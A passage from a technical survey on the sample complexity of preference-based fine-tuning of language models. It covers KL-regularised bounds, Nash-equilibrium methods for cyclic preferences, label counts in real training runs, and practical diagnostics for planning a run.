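A small loss in J_β does not imply an equally small loss in expected reward. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between two policies by √(KL/2), so a policy within ε of the best J_β has an expected reward at most

R_max √(ε/(2β))

below that of π*. In the row of the first table with a 0.1 error, this limit is 0.125 and the actual fall is 0.124. A 1/n rate for J_β therefore guarantees only 1/√n for reward. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret.

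The optimal policy π* can fall short of the highest possible reward by up to β log(1/π_ref(y)), where y is the best response. In the president example with β = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.40 below that of always writing the right name, even with unlimited labels. For this bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, β has to be about 0.022. If the best response has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 under the reference policy, β has to be 0.0002 for the same guarantee.

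Choosing β this way makes it smaller than ε, and in that regime the lower bounds scale as 1/ε² again. Liu makes the same point about using regularisation only to reach the unregularised optimum. The fast rate saves comparisons only if the developer wants the policy that maximises J_β, for example because the learned reward is unreliable far from the reference policy.

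## Bounding the error when preferences do not fit a single reward

Pooled labels can contradict every reward function, even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose 20% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 80%. A reward function that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

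Training still fits a reward to these labels. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks C first, because C wins 60% of all its comparisons. At a small β, the policy then produces C almost always, even though B beats C 60% of the time.

A policy that randomly writes A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20% avoids this weakness. Against a rival that always writes A, it wins 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 50% of comparisons, and it also wins 50% against a rival that always writes B or always writes C. Every rival policy is a mixture of the three, so none wins more than half. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to how far the winner's rate exceeds 50% when the other two are compared, here 10, 30 and 10 points.

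### The equilibrium gap

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the annotators decide the winner. Some papers call it a minimax winner or von Neumann winner. One exists for any set of preferences. If some reward explains the labels, the policy that always writes the highest-reward response is an equilibrium.

The equilibrium gap replaces suboptimality:

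gap(π) = (the highest win rate of any rival policy against π) − 1/2.

In the example, the gap is 0.3 for always writing A, 0.1 for always writing B or always writing C, 0.067 for choosing uniformly, and zero for the mixture. Papers scale the gap differently; the duality gap in Huang and colleagues' χPO paper, for instance, is four times the gap used here.

If the game includes the KL penalty, each player loses β times the KL divergence of its own policy from the reference policy, and the equilibrium is unique. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the example's equilibrium becomes 17% A, 44% B and 39% C. Measured without the penalty, this policy's gap is 0.021, so a small regularised gap doesn't guarantee an equally small unregularised one.

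### How self-play reaches the equilibrium

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that one policy playing against itself is enough to find the equilibrium. Their update is the one that DNO approximates, with a step size η in place of 1/β:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η r_t(y)),

where r_t(y) is the win rate of response y against the current policy.

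The regret against a fixed rival q is the total reward q would have earned over the T rounds minus the total the policies earned. A policy always ties with itself, so this regret is the sum of P(q beats π_t) − 1/2 over the rounds. The average policy π̄ picks one of the T policies at random for each response, so P(q beats π̄) is the average of P(q beats π_t) over the rounds. The regret divided by T is therefore the margin by which q beats π̄. If regret is low against every rival, the gap is small.

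To bound the regret, follow the divergence KL(q ‖ π_t). Each update lowers it by at least η(P(q beats π_t) − 1/2) − η²/8. Since it can never become negative, adding up the rounds gives

P(q beats π̄) − 1/2 ≤ KL(q ‖ π₁)/(ηT) + η/8.

With the best step size, the right-hand side is √(D/(2T)), where D = KL(q ‖ π₁). In the three-response example, D is at most log 3 when the starting policy is uniform, so 220 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 and 5,500 guarantee at most 0.01. For text, D depends on how unlikely the rival's responses are under π₁. If the rival always writes the same 500-token response, and its tokens have an average log-probability of −1 under π₁, then D is 500 and guaranteeing a margin of at most 0.05 takes 100,000 rounds.

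Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, of order 1/T, when one response beats every other by more than some margin and no two of the others differ by more than that margin. Allowing for cycles therefore need not slow convergence when there is a clear winner.

### Guarantees for the last policy

A developer would rather release one model than a random choice among hundreds. But in the three-response cycle, the last policy of plain self-play moves away from the equilibrium in every round. The equilibrium mixture q wins exactly half its comparisons against any policy, so the update's effect on KL(q ‖ π_t) is

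−η/2 + log E[exp(η r_t)],

with the expectation over responses from π_t. The average of r_t is 1/2, so by Jensen's inequality this change is positive unless every response has the same win rate. The policies circle the equilibrium at a growing distance while their average approaches it.

The KL penalty makes convergence of the last policy possible. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose Nash-MD, which begins each round by moving the current policy part of the way back to the reference policy. It does this with a geometric mixture, proportional to π_t^(1−ηβ) × π_ref^(ηβ). The multiplicative update then starts from this mixture and uses win rates against it. If π*_β is the regularised equilibrium, each round satisfies

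KL(π*_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The pull towards the reference policy shrinks old errors, while each step adds a new error of at most 2η². Reducing η as training proceeds gives a divergence of at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) after T rounds. At β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.01 after 80,000 rounds. By Pinsker's inequality, the policy's win rate against any opponent is then within about 7 percentage points of the equilibrium's.

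*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) also proves a 1/T rate for the last policy under self-play with a KL penalty. Its update uses the current policy as the opponent, so it avoids sampling from a geometric mixture.

Proximal-point methods converge faster. In every round they solve a game with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous policy, which makes it easier than the original game. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that exact solutions reduce the divergence by a factor of 1 + η/2 per round. Nash Mirror Prox approximates each solution with two best-response steps, so it needs two sets of win rates per round. This approximation requires η to be of order β. At β = η = 0.1, about 130 rounds reduce the divergence from 5, its largest possible starting value, to 0.01. According to *A Markov Chain Approach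 to Preference Alignment* (2026), no known method achieves geometric convergence on every preference game without such a penalty.

These round counts say little about labels, because most of the theorems assume exact win rates.

| Method | Policy covered | Feedback in the theorem | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (Swamy and colleagues) | Average | Exact win rates, with an extension to single labels | Gap of order 1/√T |
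| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | Last | Exact win rates | Divergence of order 1/(β²T) |
| *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* | Average and last | Exact win rates | Last policy converges as 1/T |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Last | Exact win rates | Divergence shrinks geometrically |
| Proximal policy gradient (Tiapkin and colleagues) | Last | Single noisy labels | Gap ε from about 1/ε² labels for one prompt, 1/ε⁴ for many |

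For a regularised gap of 0.01, the two rates in the last row give 10,000 and 100 million labels, before constants. The constants depend on the probability that the reference policy assigns to its least likely response, which is extremely small for long text. Tiapkin and colleagues recover the 1/ε² rate for many prompts under a stricter condition on those rare responses.

### From noisy labels to a gap

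A developer can instead fit a preference model P̂ to n comparisons and compute its equilibrium π̂, which takes no further labels. Let q be the rival with the highest true win rate against π̂. Under P̂, no rival beats π̂ more than half the time, so

gap(π̂) ≤ the average of P(y beats y′) − P̂(y beats y′), with y from q and y′ from π̂.

The maximum likelihood bound limits the mean squared error of P̂ on the data to 2 log(|𝒫|/δ)/n, where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference models. Moving from the data to pairs from q and π̂ multiplies this by a coverage coefficient for pairs, C_pair. Hence

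gap(π̂) ≤ √(2 C_pair log(|𝒫|/δ) / n).

The bound does not grow exponentially with the reward range, because the gap is a difference in probabilities and the proof never inverts the sigmoid. With C_pair = 100, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 340,000 comparisons guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

The saving comes with a larger class and a larger coverage coefficient. A table of 1,000 unrelated responses has 999 reward differences to learn but 499,500 preference probabilities. If q and π̂ each produce their responses ten times as often as the reference policy does, C_pair is 100 rather than 10.

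### Why covering one good policy is not enough

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pessimistic learner needs data covering only the policy it hopes to match. Huang and colleagues prove that such coverage is not enough for any method under general preferences. They construct two problems that differ only in the true preferences. In both, some equilibrium policy gives every response at most twice the probability that the reference policy gives it, and the learner knows that one of two preference models is correct. Yet for every sample size n, any learner has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8, or about 3 points of win rate, on one of the problems. Similar lower bounds already existed for two-player games, but those games lacked the symmetry of preferences, in which each player's win rate is one minus the other's.

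A three-response example shows how the failure arises when a competing response is missing from the data. The reference policy generates A and B equally often and never generates C, and A and B tie. In one world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so always generating A is an equilibrium. In the other world, A and B swap roles, so always generating B is an equilibrium. Each of these equilibrium policies has a coverage coefficient of only 2, but the data have the same distribution in both worlds because they never include C.

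A learner that always writes A loses every comparison to C in the second world. Splitting between A and B lets C win 62.5% of the time in both worlds. The best hedge is to write each response a third of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.083 in either world. No number of comparisons from this reference policy can reduce that gap.

A single reward would prevent the problem. If A and B tie, they have equal rewards, so C is either better than both or worse than both. If C is better, the best policy isn't covered, so the learner need not match it. If C is worse, the learner can ignore it. In a game, the learner must do well against C without having seen how C performs.

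Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm for fixed datasets, a self-play version of χPO. It works as follows:

1. Fit a preference model to the n labelled comparisons by least squares.
2. Draw m unlabelled pairs from the reference policy.
3. In each round, sample an opponent's response from the current policy for each prompt. The reward of any other response is its predicted margin over that opponent.
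4. Fit the next policy to the differences in reward on the m pairs, with χPO's mixed penalty for leaving the reference policy and a further penalty for leaving the previous policy.
5. Return the average of all the policies.

The guarantee rests on a local form of coverage. For any limit C, let Π_C be the rivals whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. The learned policy's duality gap is at most of order

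(advantage of the best rival over the best rival in Π_C) + C × [V_max log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝒫|/δ)/√n].

The data therefore need to cover a rival that does nearly as well against the learned policy as the strongest rival does, but not every policy in the class. In the example with the unseen response C, no covered rival does nearly as well as C, so the first term stays large. V_max multiplies only the term for unlabelled pairs, which require computation but no annotation.

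If every rival is in Π_C, solving the printed bound for n gives C² log²(|Π||𝒫|/δ)/ε² comparisons for a duality gap of ε, although the paper's discussion gives C/ε². The theorem also requires Π to contain the update of every policy under every candidate preference model, an even stronger closure condition than DNO needs.

### Preferences with a bilinear structure

Limiting the form of the preferences can reduce the number of things to learn. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that

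P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = μ(φ(x,y₁)ᵀ Θ φ(x,y₂)),

where φ gives d known features of each response and μ is a known increasing function such as the sigmoid. The unknown d × d matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the responses reverses the sign. Its rank is at most 2r, which leaves on the order of rd unknown numbers instead of one for every pair of responses.

Preferences can form a cycle with only two features. If three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and Θ has entries 0.8 and −0.8 off the diagonal, each response beats the next with probability σ(0.8 × sin 120°), or two thirds. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the same form. If the two features are a response's reward and the constant 1, the expression inside μ can equal the difference in rewards, up to scale.

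Lee and colleagues prove that the regularised gap of the fitted equilibrium is at most of order (estimation error)²/β for any strongly convex penalty, including the pure χ² divergence, which the f-divergence theorem in the previous section excluded. A simplified version for the KL penalty shows why. Let e be the largest error in any response's fitted win rate against π̂, and let d_TV be the total variation distance between π̂ and its strongest rival. Since π̂ ties with itself under both the true and the fitted preferences, the errors average to zero over its own responses, so the gap is at most 2e × d_TV. The curvature of the penalty makes the gap at least 2β × d_TV². Together these bounds give d_TV ≤ e/β, so the gap is at most 2e²/β. With β = 0.1 and win-rate errors of at most 1 percentage point, the bound is 0.002.

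To turn this into regret, the paper assumes that the available responses are diverse. A constant C_min > 0 measures how well their features cover all d directions, and the bounds deteriorate as it approaches zero. Greedy sampling, which uses the equilibrium of the current fit in every round, has regret of order

d⁴ (log T)² / (β C_min), or d² √(T/C_min) if that is smaller.

The alternative is to explore for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to one policy. Exploring for n₀ rounds adds about n₀ to the regret and leaves a squared error of about 1/n₀, so the remaining rounds add about T/(βn₀). The best choice of n₀ gives regret of about √(T/β), and the full bound is √(rT/β)/C_min². With no penalty, the regret per round after exploration is of the same order as the error rather than its square, and the same calculation gives T^(2/3).

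The regret bound for exploring first depends on d only through C_min, so it can be lower than the bound for greedy sampling even though it grows faster with T. With d = 10, r = 1, C_min = 0.1, β = 1 and a million rounds, it is 0.10 per round, ignoring constants, compared with 0.32 for greedy sampling. The logarithmic bound for greedy sampling becomes the smallest only after about 500 billion rounds. Even 0.10 is barely informative, because under the KL penalty the reference policy already has a regularised gap of at most 1/(8β), or 0.125.

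### Greedy sampling for general preferences

The greedy algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse for the Bradley-Terry model also works for general preferences, without assuming a bilinear form. The only change is that it fits a preference model instead of a reward and samples from that model's regularised equilibrium. Regret is at most of order

e^(1/β) × d_E × log(|𝒫|T/δ),

where the eluder dimension d_E now measures disagreement between preference models on pairs. As with rewards, the KL penalty limits every candidate's probability ratios to e^(1/β). The reference policy therefore covers every rival that matters, which rules out the unseen-rival problem at a cost that grows exponentially in 1/β. Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension for general preferences too, and find the same trade-off with optimism as for rewards.

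For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues state every constant. If both responses come from the reference policy,

n ≥ (8/β) × (e^(2/β) + (4/β²) e^(8/β)) × log(|𝒫|/δ)/ε

comparisons guarantee a regularised gap of ε. At β = 1 and ε = 0.01, with a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this is 160 million, while their Bradley-Terry bound for the same inputs was 200,000. The simple argument with C_pair does better here. The penalties cancel from it, and C_pair is at most e^(2/β), so 2e^(2/β) log(|𝒫|/δ)/ε² comparisons are enough, or about 2.5 million. At β = 1, the 1/ε bound is smaller only when ε is below about 0.00016. It improves the rate, but at practical accuracies it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons a developer can rely on.

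### Equilibrium or reward model?

A fitted reward is sensitive to the data when preferences form a cycle. In the opening example, the fit ranks C first if the dataset has equal numbers of each pair, but ranks A first and C last if it has no comparisons between A and C. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model with enough capacity and data does not depend on how often each pair appears, so a developer can reuse it across rounds and add new labels. They also give a nearly symmetric cycle in which a tiny change in the mix of annotators switches the reward-maximising policy from one response to another, while the equilibrium barely changes.

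Swamy and colleagues tested this on problems with three options and cyclic preferences. Self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a method that repeatedly refit a reward model usually settled on a single option far from the equilibrium. On simulated control tasks with randomly flipped labels, self-play matched the reward-model method in some cases but did noticeably worse in others. Their version of self-play used the labels directly, whereas fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

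The equilibrium is also a debatable goal. It depends on how often each response wins, not on how strongly people prefer it. In the earlier example of pooled annotators, the equilibrium policy would always produce response A, although B had the higher average reward. When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium policy chooses among responses at random, so different users can get different answers. That may be reasonable for matters of taste, but it is hard to defend for a factual question.

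Experiments on language models show modest benefits. Munos and colleagues ran a summarisation test judged by PaLM 2, in which their best Nash-MD model beat a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time and plain self-play beat it 48.9% of the time. They caution that the RLHF model relied on a different learned model and that they had not tuned the settings thoroughly. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with Nash Prox, a practical proximal-point method, which beat Online DPO 53.4% of the time. But Online DPO, which assumes a reward, beat Online IPO 52.8% of the time, even though Online IPO is a self-play method that aims at the equilibrium. They left out Nash-MD because sampling from geometric mixtures would have taken on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

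The case for the equilibrium depends mainly on how often annotators' preferences form cycles, which none of these language-model results shows. Where cycles are rare or their margins small, a reward model is more practical, since it scores each response once instead of comparing it with several others and has far fewer quantities to learn. A developer can test how much that choice hurts the policy by training a rival specifically to beat it. If the rival wins 60% of 10,000 fresh comparisons, the gap from an even win rate is about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.005. If the rival wins only half, that is weaker evidence that the policy is hard to beat, because training may have failed to find a stronger rival.

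## Estimating the comparisons a real training run would need

Any model that fits in a computer's memory belongs to a finite class, so the logarithm of the class size has a simple upper limit. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each have at most 2^(112 billion) settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 7.8 × 10^10. An adapter, a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model, has far fewer settings. A linear reward on fixed features has fewer still, with 4,096 weights for a 7-billion-parameter Llama and, according to Liu and colleagues, 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

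The table applies two of the earlier bounds to these sizes. The third column gives the number of comparisons that guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points in the fitted preference probabilities. The fourth uses the usual formula for a suboptimality of 0.1, with R_max = V_max = 1, C = 100 and the unknown constant set to 1.

| What training can change | Log class size | Comparisons for a 10-point preference error | Comparisons for a suboptimality of 0.1 |
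|---|---|---|---|
| All 7 billion weights | 78 billion | 16 trillion | 42,000 trillion |
| Adapter with 10 million weights | 110 million | 22 billion | 61 trillion |
| Linear reward, 8,192 features | 91,000 | 18 million | 50 billion |
| Linear reward, 4,096 features | 45,000 | 9.1 million | 25 billion |

### How many comparisons developers use

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists about 260,000 preference pairs, one per prompt, for its Instruct model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. For the successor to that reward model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset; some of the 140,000 votes in a set from a public chatbot arena; and some synthetic safety data.

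Some collections are much larger. *WorldPM* (2025) used 15 million preferences from public forums, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated by people and judge models together. A count of new labels can understate how many comparisons a run depends on, because developers can reuse other people's labels. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, includes no new annotation and takes its rewards from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

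Only the two largest collections exceed even the 9.1 million comparisons in the last row of the table, and both were used to train reward models with billions of weights. The estimate for a small adapter is 85,000 times Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs, and the estimate for a full 7-billion-parameter model is 60 million times that number of pairs.

### DNO's six rounds

The DNO paper is unusual in reporting costs. Rosset and colleagues' largest experiment, in early 2024, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for six rounds, with about 100,000 new prompts in each. Every round cost about $34,000 for annotation by GPT-4-Turbo and $6,000 for sampling, and training cost less than either. Annotation for the whole run came to about $204,000, or 34 cents a prompt. At that price, 16 trillion prompts would cost more than $5 trillion.

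| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4-Turbo | 7.0% | 10.7% | 16.9% | 26.7% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 10.8% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 21.8% | 22.9% | 32.1% | 33.1% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,174 | 2,795 | 2,782 | 2,539 | 3,033 | 2,856 | 2,683 |

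The paper's headline rise from 7% to 33% compares a raw win rate at the start with a length-controlled one at the end. The like-for-like gains are 27 points raw and 22 points length-controlled. That is still a large improvement on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the score on MT-Bench, a smaller test with 80 questions, hardly changed.

DNO's theorem gives no useful bound for this run. With 100,000 pairs per round and the literal class size, its upper bound on the squared total variation distance is about 780,000 even if C and R are both 1, and that distance can never exceed 1. Counting several pairs per prompt would not lower the bound much, because a smaller experiment in the same paper produced between 2.5 and 5 new pairs per prompt, and pairs that share a prompt are not independent.

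### Why the literal count is so high

For 260,000 comparisons to guarantee a 10-point preference error, the log of the class size could be at most about 1,300, equivalent to the information in a 230-byte file. Explaining the gap requires showing either that preference training chooses from a class of roughly that size or that the bound is loose for some other reason.

One candidate is low effective dimension, meaning that a few well-chosen numbers can capture most of what training changes. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trains only a few numbers that scale fixed random changes to the model's weight matrices. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Training on worked solutions, also with 13 numbers, reached only 83%. If a class that small contained the target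 for a preference task, 29,000 comparisons would guarantee an error of at most 10 points.

Part of the 15-point gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since the same untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K in the paper's second set of results. Stronger evidence comes from six mathematics benchmarks, where training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the average gain from training every weight. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs so little capacity because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. A comparison label also carries at most one bit, but these tasks were mathematics problems with known answers, and preferences about tone, safety and helpfulness may need more parameters.

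A small adapter may also represent a change that it could not have learned from scratch. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an adapter with 2.2 million weights matched a model trained by reinforcement learning, but the adapter learned by imitating that model. The paper notes that learning from scratch in such a small space may need different methods. At 16 bits per weight, even this adapter has a log class size of 24 million.

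### Compression-based bounds

Compression lets the bound depend on the information in the learned policy instead of the size of the whole class. Before seeing any labels, the analyst fixes a code that describes each possible policy in some number of bits, L, with no description forming the start of another. The proof then allows each policy a failure probability of δ/2^L. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so the union bound still holds, with 0.69L replacing log |Π| for the policy that training returns. The compressed policy must still fit the labels about as well as the true probabilities do, because any extra log loss per comparison adds directly to the bound on the squared Hellinger distance.

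Researchers first used this idea to bound how well language models predict new text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended them to models with 70 billion parameters by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. It also noted that the earlier bounds were informative only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

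The closest result to preference training is by Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks with automatically checked answers, then taught a second copy to imitate it by training just 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The resulting updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. For an update of L bits and m training prompts, the main penalty subtracted from measured accuracy is about √(0.69L/(2m)), which is 7.7 percentage points for the mathematics model, trained on 456,000 prompts. Across four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

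If preference training could produce updates of that size without losing accuracy, between 480,000 and 1.1 million comparisons would guarantee a 10-point preference error. The lower figure is less than twice the size of Olmo 3's preference set. But the result depends on deliberately compressing the model, and Zhu and colleagues got no informative bound from an ordinary adapter on the same model. Their bound also shows only that accuracy carries over to new prompts from the same distribution. It does not bound suboptimality, the distance to the best policy.

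Compressing an ordinary adapter after training saves much less. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, looked for the smallest file that keeps 90% of the benefit of supervised fine-tuning. In one test, storing an adapter at about one bit per weight kept 86% of the benefit. At that rate, a 10-million-weight adapter would still need 1.4 billion comparisons for the 10-point guarantee. The size of the smallest file depended on the dataset and the base model, and it grew when the training data had more distinct content. A developer therefore can't use the compressed size from one run to plan another.

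### Limited search and loose constants

Training may also reach only a small part of its policy class. With the N response pairs and the random seed fixed, the labels can come out in 2^N ways, so training can return at most 2^N different policies, however many weights the model has. For 260,000 pairs, this reduces the log class size from 78 billion to 180,000. That is still too large, because putting 0.69N into the maximum likelihood bound only limits the average squared error over those pairs to 1.4, and a squared error can't exceed 1 anyway. The explanation works only if most changes to the labels leave the learned policy nearly the same. That is plausible for a short run with a low learning rate, but no one has turned it into a useful count of reachable policies for a full-size preference run.

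Loose constants are the best-established cause, because comparing upper and lower bounds reveals them directly. XPO's formula gives 300 million comparisons for a two-candidate problem that about 100 informative labels would settle. However, constants can't explain the third column of the table, where the only constant is 2 and nearly all of the 16 trillion comes from the class size. They matter more in the fourth column, where converting preference error to policy error multiplies the count by another 2,700.

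### Measuring the other inputs

Log-ratios are the easiest input to measure. For each response, the developer adds up the token log-probabilities under the trained policy and subtracts the same sum under the reference policy. Both sums should come from the same software, since text-generation and training programs give slightly different probabilities. A consistent difference of 0.001 per token adds 0.5 to the log-ratio of a 500-token response. Multiplying log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards, which the developer can check against the labels. At β = 0.1, a response whose log-ratio is 60 higher than its competitor's has a predicted win rate of 99.8%. If annotators choose such responses only 90% of the time, the policy has moved too far from the reference policy.

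Coverage is harder to measure, because the responses that matter most may be missing from the sample. The natural way to estimate it is to draw responses from the reference policy and give each a weight w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The average of w² estimates the average-ratio version of C. The average of w should be close to 1, which provides a check on the estimate. In the president example, there is a 61% chance that 50 samples from the reference policy all give the wrong name. If they do, every weight is 0.40 for the policy that writes the right name 60% of the time. The average weight is then also 0.40, which means the sample has missed 60% of the new policy's output. Without this check, the equal weights would suggest excellent coverage, although the true C is 36.

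For long responses, the weights vary too much for this estimate to be reliable. Samples from the new policy still give a lower limit on C. If half of them have a log-ratio of at least 10, then C is at least e^10/2, or about 11,000. A lower limit can show that coverage is poor, but not that it is good.

Measuring the preference error directly is usually a better guide than C to whether the next round needs fresh samples. The developer uses the duplicate-label method described earlier to estimate the squared preference error on several thousand pairs from the old policy and several thousand from the new one. If it is 0.01 on the old pairs and 0.04 on the new ones, the squared error has grown by a factor of 4. This factor applies to one fitted model, whereas C allows for the worst error that any model in the class could make.

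Estimating a reward gap requires repeated labels on the same pair. Twenty unanimous labels show, with 95% confidence, only that the better response wins at least 86% of the time, which is a gap of at least 1.8. Confirming a gap of at least 5 takes about 450 unanimous labels. R_max is therefore an assumption about the most lopsided pairs, and few developers could afford the labels to test it. Some pipelines have no finite R_max. Many of Olmo 3's pairs take the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with no annotator involved. The larger model's response always wins in these pairs, but under the Bradley-Terry model any finite gap would give the smaller model's response some chance of winning.

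| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Held-out preference error stops falling as comparisons are added | The policy class lacks the target, or the preference model is wrong |
| Training loss is far below held-out loss | Too few comparisons for the effective class size |
| Error is low on old pairs and high on the new policy's pairs | Poor coverage |
| The largest log-ratios grow every round | The ratio bound V_max does not hold |
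| Nearly all sampled pairs contain equivalent responses | Too little exploration |
| Majority preferences form cycles | No single reward explains the labels |
| Preference error falls while an independent test gets worse | The labels reward the wrong thing |

The last sign is compatible with every assumption in the theorems. Olmo 3's developers saw a related pattern when they varied the amount of preference data. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. The developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune. The bounds in earlier sections can't produce such a peak, because the guaranteed error always falls as N grows.

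### Planning a run

Learning curves are a better basis for a budget than the class size. Suppose the squared preference error on held-out pairs is 0.020 after 50,000 comparisons and 0.014 after 100,000. The bound for a class that does not contain the target has the form a + b/N, and fitting it to these two measurements gives a = 0.008 and b = 600. Doubling the data again would reduce the error to 0.011, and no amount of data would take it below 0.008. Since b corresponds to 2 log |Π|, this run behaves as if its log class size were about 300 instead of 78 billion. The estimate shows which term dominates, but it is not a guarantee, because a bound only limits the error from above. Here the developer would soon gain more from a better policy class or preference model than from more labels.

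Large-scale measurements support planning from fitted curves. *WorldPM* reports that test loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, for models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a logarithmic formula for a preference model's accuracy. If the logarithm is natural, each doubling of the dataset adds about one percentage point. The same paper found quite different curves on another dataset, so developers should fit the curve to their own run.

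The bounds can also suggest where to sample, since their dependence on C favours pairs that are representative of the next policy's responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) chose pairs for the information they provide about the best policy. In tests with a known reward, this design did almost as well as one that used the true reward to choose pairs. The paper concludes that the most likely responses under the reference policy are not necessarily the most informative. The advantage of choosing pairs this way may be small in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in online DPO with 10,000 pairs per setting and found random selection hard to beat.

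DNO's two experiments offer a rough comparison of ways to split a budget between rounds. The smaller run had a length-controlled win rate of 22.6% after three rounds of about 20,000 prompts. The larger run had 21.8% after three rounds of about 100,000, and reached 33.1% only after three more. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the number of prompts in each, though they did not test this directly and the two runs used different mixtures of prompts. Their suspicion agrees with the theory of on-policy sampling, in which a larger batch can't replace the improvement in coverage from a new round. Extra rounds are also risky because an annotation error in one round affects all later ones, and the only remedy they found was to go back to the round that introduced it.

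None of these uses depends on the absolute count, which can be wrong by a factor of millions. A small suboptimality also does not make a model safe. Suboptimality is an average over prompts, so it can be 0.01 even when the loss is 10 on one prompt in a thousand. It also applies only to prompts like those in training.

Every bound measures agreement with the labels. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs in Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. A policy that learned this bias perfectly would have no preference error. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in their chat data, but no sample-complexity bound could have shown that this was necessary. In the smaller DNO run, GPT-4-Turbo both supplied the labels and judged the final win rate, which rose from 7% to 25%. Over the same three rounds, the model's accuracy on GSM8K,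 which has known answers, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.
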